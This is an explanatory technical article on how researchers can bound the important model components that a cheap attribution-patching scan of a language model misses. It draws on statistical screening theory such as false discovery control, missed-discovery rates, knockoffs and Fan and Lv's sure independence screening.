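# Statistical guarantees that a large scan of components missed nothing important

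## Searching a model for the components behind a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such a network's behaviour by its internal parts. Much of this work begins with a search for the parts that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can test any one part exactly by changing it and running the model again, but a large model has far too many parts to test them all. Researchers usually score every part with an approximation that needs less computation, then run the exact test only on the parts with the highest scores. The remaining parts go untested, and some of them may matter.

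A researcher who has tested only some of a model's components needs to know how confident to be that none of the others are important. Statisticians faced a very similar problem before language models existed, when they looked for a few useful variables among many thousands, and they proved theorems about it. Whether those theorems apply here depends on facts about language models that have to be measured.

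### What is on the list

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. The MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each producing a single number. "Component" can mean any of these. A candidate is one item on the list the researcher has chosen to search.

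The length of the list of components depends mostly on how finely the researcher divides the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked with small models of two to four billion parameters. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components if each attention head and each whole MLP block counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each neuron does.

A neuron produces a new number at every token, and it may matter at only one of them, such as "Colosseum". In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore treat each neuron at each position as a separate candidate. They count 2.7 billion neuron candidates for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Testing each candidate once would take about a month at a thousand model runs a second.

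Neurons are also awkward units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many match a recognisable concept. Using features makes the full list of components long again. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sets of 16,000 to about a million features for single sites inside Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred of those features are active at a given token position, but a prompt of 1,024 tokens would still leave something like a hundred thousand active candidates.

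### The exact test: activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores each component's value (its activation). The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one component's activation with its stored Louvre value and lets the later layers compute from there. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Setting the component to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also remove whatever the component contributes to writing English or stating facts. The swap mostly preserves those contributions, because they are common to both prompts.

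To turn this into a number, the researcher chooses a metric L that measures the behaviour, for instance the negative log probability of "Rome". Call the prompt that shows the behaviour the clean prompt and the other one the contrasting prompt. The effect of component n, in the definition that Kramár and colleagues use, is

I(n) = average over prompt pairs of [ L(clean run with n set to its contrasting value) − L(clean run) ]

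and its importance is the absolute value, c(n) = |I(n)|. Each candidate costs one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every prompt pair.

### The cheap score: attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. If the swap is a small change, its effect should be close to the size of the change times the slope of the metric at the starting point. This is a first-order Taylor approximation:

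Î(n) = (contrasting value of n − clean value of n) × (gradient of L with respect to n, on the clean run)

Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6. For a component made up of several numbers, such as the output of an attention head, the estimate is the sum of these products over all entries.

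Attribution patching is fast because backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train these networks, computes the slope for every component in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair are therefore enough to score all the candidates, however many there are. Nanda calculated the savings in forward passes for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

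When the researcher uses many prompt pairs, the score and its target are defined slightly differently. The target, c(n), is the absolute value of the average effect, whereas Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimated effects. Their method prevents positive and negative estimates on different prompts from cancelling and hiding a component. It scores a component too high when its real effects do cancel, but that is safer than scoring it too low.

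### Scan and verification

Kramár and colleagues compute the approximate score for all candidates, sort them by its absolute size, and apply activation patching from the top of the list down, a step they call verification. The first pass is the scan, and the candidates it ranks too low for verification are the discards. This two-step approach is now common. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe broad searches as using approximations, with direct interventions kept for a short list. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, treat verifying the largest estimates as the baseline that any more sophisticated use of the same budget has to beat.

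Verifying a scan's top candidates reveals its false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose a researcher verifies the top 1,000 of the 2.7 billion Chinchilla candidates. If 900 of them do nothing, the researcher has wasted 900 runs but knows which 900. If a neuron with a large effect is ranked 1,001st, the results won't show it. The only sure way to find it is to test the discarded candidates, which the scan was meant to avoid. Nanda had already remarked that false negatives matter far more than false positives in a heuristic search of this sort.

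In practice, researchers often rely on judgement to decide whether they have missed anything important. The feature analysis in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, on the grounds that the rest are "unlikely to be important" and that larger graphs strain the computer's memory. That may well be right, but the paper attaches no probability to it. Ameisen and colleagues do measure what they lose when they prune their graphs of active features. They typically remove nine nodes in ten and lose 20% of the explained behaviour. But that figure is a total, so it doesn't show whether the loss comes from many weak features or a few fairly strong ones.

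### What counts as relevant

Effects vary in size, and probably very few components have an effect of exactly zero, so the researcher has to fix a threshold θ before the search. A candidate is relevant if c(n) ≥ θ. A miss is a relevant candidate that the search discards.

Whether a candidate is relevant is less objective than it looks, because c(n) depends on the metric, the prompts and the type of intervention as well as the component. Changing any of the first three can change which candidates are relevant.

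Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that the choice of metric can change which components a scan detects. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They could compare their results with earlier work that had mapped the heads behind this behaviour by hand. Two of the known heads push against the right answer. Using a contrasting prompt made by swapping a name, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of these two heads when they measured the probability of the right answer, but both when they measured the difference between the raw scores of the two names.

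The choice of prompts matters at least as much. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it, the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a sentence about the country that Angela Merkel leads and the same sentence about Joe Biden. This comparison finds components that handle the person, but it cannot find components that register that the answer should be a country, since these do the same thing on both prompts. Averaging over prompts can also hide components that matter on only a few of them. In a set of 120 prompt pairs, a component that moves the metric by 1.0 on a single pair and has no effect on the others has an average effect below 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded only to one particular name.

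Kramár and colleagues insert contrasting values into the clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Nanda originally proposed the reverse, inserting clean values into the contrasting run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Other researchers replace a component's value with its average over a dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares several such methods on known circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) and concludes that the original researchers might have found a different circuit if they had chosen another method. A candidate's "true effect" therefore means only the exact result of the chosen test.

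Once all these choices are in place, a candidate can end up in one of four ways:

| | Effect at or above θ | Effect below θ |
|---|---|---|
| High in the scan, so the researcher verifies it | Found | False positive, which verification exposes |
| Low in the scan, so nobody tests it | Miss | Correct discard |

After verification, the researcher knows both numbers in the upper row but only the sum of the lower row. Several different error rates can be calculated from this table, and people easily confuse them. The question is what a researcher who has verified K of N candidates can claim about the relevant ones among the other N − K, with what confidence, and on which assumptions.

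### Three sources of misses

The answer depends on why a relevant candidate might rank low, and there are three quite separate reasons.

One problem is too little data. I(n) is an average over all the prompt pairs of interest, and the researcher has only a sample of them. Li and Subramani's results suggest how much the sample can matter. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10% of components by a gradient-based score, then measured what share of that list was made up of components that made the list in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Some of that variation may be real, because the model uses different neurons on different inputs, and some may be noise in the score. In either case, a ranking of neurons from one prompt is a poor predictor of the ranking from another, and the remedy is to use more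 prompts.

More prompts do not help if the score is inaccurate. Attribution patching approximates the network's curved response with a straight line, so its estimates can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation for one of the models (r = 0.089). Averaging over prompts cannot be relied on to remove the error, because Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt within a task. A scan can still work when the correlation over the whole list is poor, because it only needs to put each candidate on the right side of the cut. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang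 and colleagues recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects per prompt by verifying the candidates with the largest estimates. But θ may lie well below the tenth-largest effect, and this result does not show how reliable the estimates are that far down the list.

Finally, the effect of overwriting a component may not reflect its importance. If components A and B can each produce the right answer alone, overwriting either one has almost no effect, even though together they are the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in the other direction would find A and B here, but that it fails when the answer requires both together, because restoring only one then has no effect. Tests on real models miss components too. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and used no approximation, so neither sparse data nor approximation error is an obvious explanation. Yet whether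 they measured probability or the difference in raw scores, they detected at most one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. They counted a head as detected only if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, and a looser criterion might have caught more. They concluded that finding the full set takes a more targeted form of patching and a lot of manual inspection.

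Components like A and B do not count as misses under the definition above, because their c(n) is below θ. A guarantee about c(n) can therefore be correct even when the search has left out the entire mechanism.

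## Ways to measure what a scan missed

Suppose a scan covers a million candidates, of which 100 are relevant. It keeps 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 are relevant. The full counts are:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Discarded | 50 | 999,750 | 999,800 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The row label "Reported" follows the statistical literature, where there is usually no exact test after the procedure, so researchers report whatever the procedure keeps as relevant. Statisticians have derived many error measures from tables like this one. Several have similar names, but for the counts here their values range from 0.005% to 75%.

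### Shares of different totals

The false discovery proportion is the share of reported candidates that are irrelevant, here 150/200 or 75%. It shows how much of a verification budget would be wasted. The false nondiscovery proportion is the share of discarded candidates that are relevant, 50/999,800 or about 0.005%. The missed proportion is the share of relevant candidates that the scan discarded, 50/100 or 50%.

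The figure of 0.005% looks reassuring only because relevant candidates are rare. Discarding the whole list unexamined would give a false nondiscovery proportion of just 0.01%. Cai and Sun (2017), in *Optimal Screening and Discovery of Sparse Signals*, point out that this measure is insensitive because it is close to zero whenever signals (their term for relevant candidates) are sparse. Jeng, Zhang and Tzeng (2018), in *Efficient Signal Inclusion With Genomic Applications*, add that a low value does not guarantee a low missed proportion. The measure gives the chance that a randomly picked discard is relevant, not the share of relevant candidates that the scan missed.

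The abbreviation FNR makes the confusion worse. In *A Scan Procedure for Multiple Testing* (2018), it stands for the expected missed proportion. The paper notes that Genovese and Wasserman defined FNR differently in 2002, but says "there is no substantial difference". In the example above, the two definitions give values that differ by a factor of ten thousand, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a low FNR.

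### Averages and probabilities

All three proportions describe a single run. A different sample of prompts would change the scores and move some relevant candidates above or below the cut. The researcher cannot calculate the missed proportion for the actual run, because that requires knowing how many relevant candidates exist. A guarantee therefore has to describe how the procedure behaves over all the samples it might have received.

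The false discovery rate (FDR) and the false nondiscovery rate are the expected values of the corresponding proportions. For misses, Cai and Sun use the missed discovery rate, which is the expected number of relevant candidates missed divided by the expected number that exist. For a given model, behaviour and θ, the number that exist is fixed, so the missed discovery rate equals the expected missed proportion.

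An average can conceal large swings. Nie and Wu (2023), in *Large-scale Multiple Testing*, raise this objection to the FDR, and it applies equally to misses. Jeng and colleagues therefore proposed the signal missing rate, which is the probability of losing more than a chosen share ε of the relevant candidates:

SMR(ε) = P(missed proportion > ε)

The strictest measure is the probability of at least one miss. *Asymptotically optimal sequential FDR and pFDR control with (or without) prior information* (2019) calls this the "type 2 familywise error rate", by analogy with the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive.

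Two imaginary scans show how much these measures can differ. Both miss half of the 100 relevant candidates on average. Scan A misses each candidate with probability 50%, independently of the others. Scan B finds all 100 on half of the possible prompt samples and none on the other half.

| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| Signal missing rate, ε = 60% | 1.8% | 50% |
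| Probability of any miss | almost 100% | 50% |

Real scans may partly resemble B, because every candidate's score comes from the same prompts and one unlucky sample can distort many scores at once.

Avoiding every miss is much harder than keeping the average miss rate low. If a scan independently keeps each of 100 relevant candidates with probability 99%, its missed discovery rate is 1%, but it loses at least one of them in 63% of runs. To lower that 63% to 5%, it would have to keep each one with probability 99.95%.

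The measures so far count every miss equally, but the 50 misses in the example might all have effects just above θ, or one of them might be the most important component in the model. An upper bound on the largest missed effect is a number B such that, with a stated confidence, no discard has an effect c(n) greater than B. If θ is 0.1 and the strongest missed candidate has an effect of 0.8, a correct bound must be at least 0.8, however few misses there are. A later section describes a test that gives such a bound.

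### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the best-known way to control the FDR, which uses p-values. A candidate's p-value is the probability that a candidate with no effect would get a score at least as extreme as the one observed.

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m candidates and sort them from smallest to largest.
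2. Choose the FDR to tolerate, q.
3. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with the limit q × i/m.
4. Find the largest i whose p-value is within its limit, and report the first i candidates.

If nearly all the candidates have no effect, about m × p of them will get a p-value below p by chance. A researcher who cuts the list at p and reports i candidates should therefore expect a false share of at most about mp/i. The limit in step 3 keeps this share at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR stays within q when the test statistics are independent.

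Their example is a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients on 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. With q = 5%, the first five limits are 0.0033, 0.0067, 0.0100, 0.0133 and 0.0167. The fourth p-value is within its limit and all the later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure reports four outcomes, the fourth of which is a reduction in deaths. The older Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%, reports only outcomes with p-values under 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It would have reported the first three outcomes and omitted the reduction in deaths. An outcome's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the treatment did not affect it.

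Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) does not limit how many real effects a scan misses. Benjamini and Hochberg count the false discovery proportion as zero when there are no discoveries, so a method that never reports anything has an FDR of zero. In a study of human height, Jeng and colleagues analysed 340,359 genetic variants that together explained 53.7% of the variation in height. Multiple testing on the full set identified none of them, because each variant's effect was too small to detect.

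Even the best available trade between false discoveries and misses can leave most real effects undiscovered when they are weak. Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing* that Benjamini–Hochberg achieves the best possible rate for this trade, up to constant factors, in the model they studied. Real effects are also harder to find in longer scans. In Benjamini and Hochberg's own simulations, which tested at most 64 hypotheses, the share of real effects found fell as the number of hypotheses rose.

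The FDR also addresses the problem of too many false leads, which matters less here. Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind uses such as drug screening, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. Here verification removes the false leads, so the final report in the running example would contain 50 candidates, all relevant. Its false discovery proportion would be zero, but its missed proportion would still be 50%.

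### A case: knockoffs on learned features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied FDR control to a language model. Enkhbayar took a sparse autoencoder, a network that produces learned features, trained on a middle layer of the small open model Pythia-70M. The aim was to find which of its 32,768 features carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative, using 4,096 labelled sentences. The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation.

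The method, model-X knockoffs, gives each feature a synthetic double. The doubles imitate the correlations among the real features, but they carry no information about the label beyond what the real features already contain. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on all 1,024 inputs and calculated for each feature

W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its double|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its double as to beat it. The number of features with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W ≥ t. The researcher takes the smallest t for which

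(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports every feature with W ≥ t. With q = 10%, the threshold came out at 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed.

If the doubles are good imitations, then on average at most 10% of the features reported this way are irrelevant. The doubles may not be good imitations, because Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, which only roughly fits features that are often exactly zero. "Relevant" here means that a feature helps predict the label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not establish a causal effect on the model's output, which is what activation patching measures.

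The larger problem is Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 unselected features, 75% of the total, "represent noise or spurious correlations". FDR control cannot support this, since it limits errors only among the 129 selected features. In the published figures, 203 of the 383 had a positive W and 180 had a zero or negative one. Irrelevant features should split about evenly between positive and negative. The small surplus of positives may come from real features that fell short of the threshold, or from chance.

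The 32,256 features that the first cut removed were never tested. Enkhbayar concedes that the cut may miss rare but important features, and the results give some reason to worry. Two of the ten strongest features were active on fewer than 7% of the inputs, so infrequent activity does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

### Controlling the missed proportion directly

Drug companies have the same problem as researchers who scan language models. The companies test a large library of compounds cheaply, send a small fraction (say, the top 1%) to more expensive tests, and do not return to the rest. Cai and Sun designed a procedure that limits misses in the cheap stage. It starts with the full list and removes candidates from the bottom.

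1. Estimate the probability that each candidate is relevant, given its score x. This is 1 − (1 − π) f₀(x)/f(x), where π is the share of candidates that are relevant, f₀ is the distribution of scores among irrelevant candidates and f is the distribution among all candidates.
2. Discard the candidate with the lowest probability, then the next lowest, and keep a running total of these probabilities. The total is the expected number of misses so far.
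3. Stop when a further discard would take the total above α × πN, where α is the missed proportion to tolerate and N is the length of the list.

With 100 relevant candidates and a tolerance of 10%, the researcher can go on discarding until the expected number of misses reaches ten.

The procedure needs π in order to weigh the candidates and again in order to know when to stop. Jeng and Hu (2022), in *Weak Signal Inclusion Under Sparsity and Dependence*, use a formula that makes the dependence easier to see. If a scan reports R candidates, F of them irrelevant, and s relevant candidates exist in total, then

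missed proportion = 1 − (R − F)/s

The researcher knows R and can estimate F from how irrelevant candidates usually score. In the running example, R is 200 and F is about 150, so the scan has found about 50 relevant candidates. If s is 100, the scan has missed 50% of the relevant candidates. A researcher who believes s is 60 would calculate 17%, and one who believes it is 50 would calculate zero.

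Jeng and colleagues' procedures for the signal missing rate also start by estimating s. They keep the top s candidates and then continue down the list. If the first s + j candidates include every relevant one, exactly j of them are irrelevant, and the last p-value should be about as large as the j-th smallest p-value among irrelevant candidates. If some relevant candidates are still missing, more than j of the first s + j are irrelevant, and the last p-value will tend to be larger. The researcher stops at the first j where the last p-value is small enough.

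The strictness of the stopping rule makes a great difference. In a simulation with 5,000 variables, 250 of them relevant, Jeng and colleagues' cautious first version kept all 5,000 unless the effects were very strong, in which case it kept 4,905. It met its guarantee by discarding almost nothing, which is as useless as an FDR procedure that reports nothing. A second version with a less demanding stopping rule kept between 288 and 348. They proved that the second version's probability of losing more than any fixed share of the relevant candidates tends to zero as the list grows. The proof assumes that the estimate of s is consistent (it converges on the true number) and that not too many irrelevant candidates rank above the last relevant one. The guarantee still permits some misses, provided their share of the relevant candidates tends to zero.

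On the height data, the second version kept 2.1% of the variants, about 7,100, and these accounted for nearly all of the 53.7%. Multiple testing, by contrast, selected no variants. The share explained by the 7,100 may be somewhat too high if the same people's data was used both to choose the variants and to measure what they explain.

When effects are weak, the estimate of s tends to be too low. Jeng and Hu explain that their procedure then cuts the list too early, so the missed proportion exceeds its target, as it did in their simulations. A researcher would get no warning, because the formula would still show the target as met.

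These procedures also require the researcher to know how irrelevant candidates score. In many experiments, the researcher can learn this from theory or by shuffling the data. Another option is to include controls, which are items known to have no effect. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls* (Gao and Zhao, 2023) discusses a study of 740 proteins from the cell membrane that used 2,067 proteins from other parts of the cell as controls. A membrane protein's p-value is then its rank among the controls. It is less clear what the controls would be in a language model, where a researcher can rarely be sure that a neuron is irrelevant without testing it. The scores also contain approximation error, which does not behave like ordinary sampling noise.

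### A lower bound on the number of effects, but no upper bound

Since everything depends on s, it would help to estimate it from the scores, but this is only partly possible. Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, studied a sky survey that detects small objects beyond Neptune by the dimming of stars they pass in front of. The survey makes about 100 billion tests a year, among which astronomers expect between tens and a few thousand real events. They care more about the number of real events than about identifying each one.

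Meinshausen and Rice begin with the fact that p-values of irrelevant candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction t of them should fall below any cutoff t. If F(t) is the fraction of all p-values below t, then any surplus of F(t) over t, beyond what luck can explain, must come from relevant candidates. Their lower bound on the share of relevant candidates is

the largest value, over all t, of [F(t) − t − allowance for luck at t] / (1 − t)

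In the running example, the cutoff that 200 candidates passed is about t = 0.00015. By chance alone, 150 candidates would fall below it, so the surplus is 50. The allowance has to hold at every cutoff at once, and for 95% confidence it is roughly 40 candidates here. At this cutoff the researcher can therefore claim only that at least about ten relevant candidates exist, when there are really 100, though another cutoff might give a somewhat higher bound. A researcher who put s = 10 into Jeng and Hu's formula would conclude that the scan had missed nothing. With weaker effects the bound can be zero, as it was for two methods of this kind in some of the simulations for *Higher criticism* (2014).

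No comparable method gives an upper bound. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in counting the peaks (modes) of an unknown distribution. For example, a sample can justify the claim, with 95% confidence, that the distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because there might be further peaks too slight to detect in the sample.

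In *Estimation and Confidence Sets for Sparse Normal Mixtures*, Cai, Jin and Low (2007) apply this reasoning to the share of effects that are nonzero. They conclude that if nonzero effects can be of any positive size, an upper bound on their share must always equal 1. No realistic amount of data can distinguish a list where every effect is zero from one where every effect is, say, a billionth. If "relevant" meant "not exactly zero", all million candidates in the example might be relevant. The scan would then have missed 999,800 of them, or 99.98%, and its scores would look the same as if those effects were zero.

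The solution is to count only effects above a certain size. In *Estimating the Number and Effect Sizes of Non-null Hypotheses*, Brennan, Vinayak and Jamieson (2020) estimate how many hypotheses have an effect greater than γ. They consider every distribution of effects that could plausibly have produced the observed scores, and take the one with the fewest effects above γ. This gives a lower bound that holds for all values of γ at once. They wanted a lower bound because scientists planning an expensive experiment need to know how many discoveries it is sure to make.

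A researcher worried about misses could reverse the method and take the plausible distribution with the most effects above θ. This gives a real upper bound on the number of such effects, provided θ is large enough compared with the noise in the scores that many effects above it would visibly change the distribution of scores. The bound would still be too loose for the running example. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, Brennan and colleagues' margin for what counts as plausible is about 0.14% of the list, or some 1,360 candidates. The researcher would have to allow for around a thousand relevant candidates when only 100 exist. When relevant candidates are this rare, the researcher has to test some of the discards to get a useful limit on misses.

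A guarantee about misses therefore needs a threshold θ, which the researcher has to choose. The scores don't determine θ, but they limit the choice, because effects far below the noise cannot be detected in them. Cai and Sun ask the user to set θ to the smallest effect worth finding, and regard misses below it as "inconsequential". Alternatively, the researcher can fix the confidence level and report the smallest θ for which the data rule out any missed effect above θ. This value is the upper bound B on the largest missed effect.

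## When scoring candidates one at a time keeps every relevant one

Any guarantee about how many relevant candidates a scan missed requires an assumption about how relevant candidates behave, because the scores alone cannot determine that number. Fan and Lv (2008) proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*. They gave conditions under which a scan that scores each variable separately keeps every relevant one with a probability that tends to one as the data grow, a property they called sure screening.

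Their setting is linear regression. Each of n observations has an outcome Y and the values of p variables (p is a count here, not a p-value), and

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

Most of the coefficients β are zero, and a variable is relevant if its coefficient is not. There are usually far more variables than observations, so ordinary regression on all of them has no unique answer. Fan and Lv's method, sure independence screening, shortens the list first:

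1. Rescale every variable to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Score each variable by the absolute value of its correlation with Y, ignoring all the others. This is its marginal correlation.
3. Keep the d variables with the highest scores, where d is usually smaller than n, and apply a more careful method to those.

Fan and Lv tried this on leukaemia data covering 7,129 genes per patient. They used 38 patients to select 16 genes, and a classifier based on those genes then correctly identified the type of leukaemia in 33 of 34 other patients. The 16 genes were enough for a good diagnosis, but this does not show that the other 7,113 are irrelevant.

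### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes a sequence of problems in which n grows and p may grow with it. Fan and Lv assume the following:

1. The number of variables grows no faster than about exp(n^ξ), where ξ is less than 1 − 2κ and κ comes from the third condition. This allows p to be enormously larger than n.
2. The noise has a normal distribution, and the joint distribution of the variables has a certain symmetry. A multivariate normal distribution satisfies this.
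3. The variance of Y stays bounded, and every nonzero coefficient is at least of order n^(−κ) in absolute size.
4. The largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix is at most of order n^τ. This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the variables can have when the squared weights add up to one. It equals 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and rises as they become more alike, so the condition limits collinearity.
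5. Every relevant variable has |cov(Y, Xᵢ)| ≥ c|βᵢ| for some fixed c > 0. A variable that matters alongside the others must therefore also show a link with Y when the researcher looks at it alone.

If 2κ + τ is less than 1, a shortlist whose length d grows a little faster than n^(2κ+τ) is long enough, and

P(the scan keeps every relevant variable) = 1 − O(exp(−C n^(1−2κ) / log n))

where C is a positive constant, and the O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

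The exponent κ describes how weak the relevant effects may be. Random error in an estimated covariance shrinks like n^(−1/2), so κ must be below 1/2 for the weakest effects to be distinguishable from that error. Weaker effects and stronger collinearity both require a longer shortlist. For example, with κ = 1/4, τ = 0 and 10,000 observations, d must be more than some multiple of 100, though the theorem does not give the multiple.

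Collinearity can make the scan miss relevant variables, because irrelevant variables that are correlated with them are also correlated with the outcome. Fan and Lv simulated an outcome Y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ + noise, with the same correlation between every pair of variables. If that correlation is 0.9, each relevant variable has a covariance of 5 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 14 with Y, and each irrelevant one has 13.5. With 1,000 variables, 20 observations and a shortlist of 19, the scan kept all three relevant variables in 20.5% of the simulated data sets when the variables were uncorrelated, and in 8.5% when the correlation was 0.9. With 70 observations and a shortlist of 69, the figures were 100% and 97%.

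### Why the theorem holds

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no relevant variable gets a low score by chance. A score is roughly an average over n observations, and the third and fifth conditions together imply that its expected value for a relevant variable is at least of order n^(−κ). The probability that such an average differs from its expected value by at least half that amount is about exp(−C n^(1−2κ)), or slightly more in Fan and Lv's version because of the extra log n.

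That covers one variable. To cover all of them, Fan and Lv use a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With p variables, the bound is p times larger. *Regularization After Retention in Ultrahigh Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (Weng, Feng and Qiao, 2013) states the theorem with this factor of p written out. Fan and Lv absorb it into the constant C, because the first condition keeps log p smaller than the exponent once n is large.

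The second part shows that few irrelevant variables can score as high as the relevant ones. The limit on collinearity keeps the sum of all p squared scores below a multiple of p × n^(τ−1). Each relevant variable has a squared score of at least order n^(−2κ). The number of variables that can score as high as the weakest relevant one is therefore at most of order

p × n^(τ−1) / n^(−2κ) = p / n^(1−2κ−τ)

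The researcher can cut the list to about this length without losing any relevant variables. Fan and Lv then apply the same argument to the shortened list and repeat it until fewer than n variables remain. The ranking stays the same, so these cuts are equivalent to a single cut at d.

### A relevant variable with a score of zero

Fan and Lv also constructed a case that breaks the fifth condition:

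Y = 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 15√ρ X₄ + noise

All variables have variance 1. X₄ has a correlation of √ρ with every other variable, and the others have a correlation of ρ with each other. With ρ = 0.5, the coefficient of X₄ is about −10.6, the largest of the four. But its covariance with Y is

cov(Y, X₄) = 5√ρ + 5√ρ + 5√ρ − 15√ρ = 0

X₄ lowers Y directly, but it tends to be high when X₁, X₂ and X₃ are high, and they raise Y by exactly as much, so X₄ has zero covariance with Y. Irrelevant variables also have zero covariance with Y (15ρ − 15ρ = 0). More data would only bring X₄'s score closer to zero, so the scan can't tell it apart from them at any sample size.

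In the simulations with 1,000 variables, the scan did not keep all four relevant variables in any of the 200 data sets, whether there were 20, 50 or 70 observations. With 100 variables, it kept all four in 2.5% of data sets with 20 observations, 49% with 50 and 74% with 70. This increase may not come from the extra data alone, because Fan and Lv also lengthened the shortlist with the sample, from 19 to 49 to 69 variables, and a scan that keeps 69 variables out of 100 will often keep X₄ by chance.

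Exact cancellation requires a precise balance, but partial cancellation can also push a relevant variable below the cutoff. The two-sample tests that biologists have used for years to pick out genes in disease studies amount to ranking genes by marginal correlation. Fan and Lv warn in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) that such tests can miss important genes.

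### Repeating the scan

Fan and Lv responded to this problem with iterative screening. The researcher runs the scan, selects a few variables from the shortlist with a more careful method, and regresses Y on them. The researcher then scores the remaining variables against the residuals (the part of Y that the selected variables do not explain), and repeats the process until enough variables have been selected.

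The cancellation example shows why this can work. With ρ = 0.5, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each have a covariance of 2.5 with Y, so a large enough sample puts them at the top of the first scan. The best fit using only these three gives each a coefficient of 1.25. X₄ has zero covariance with Y, but once this fit is subtracted from Y, its covariance with the residuals is −1.25 × 3 × √0.5 = −2.65. For an irrelevant variable, the covariance is −1.25 × 3 × 0.5 = −1.88, so X₄ now has the strongest expected score of all the remaining variables. In Fan and Lv's simulations, iterative screening found all four variables in every data set.

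Fan and Lv left open how far iteration relaxes the conditions for sure screening, and five years later Weng and colleagues still described the theoretical properties of iterative screening as unknown. In *On the sure screening properties of iteratively sure independence screening algorithms*, Zhang, Jiang and Lan (2018) proved that it keeps every relevant variable with probability tending to one, without the marginal condition. Their proof instead requires a stricter condition on collinearity. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix must lie between two fixed positive limits for every subset of variables up to a certain size, which grows with n.

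Fan and Lv's example does not meet this requirement. For any m of its variables other than X₄, the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1 + (m − 1)/2, which grows without limit as m grows. The theorem therefore does not explain the perfect results in that simulation.

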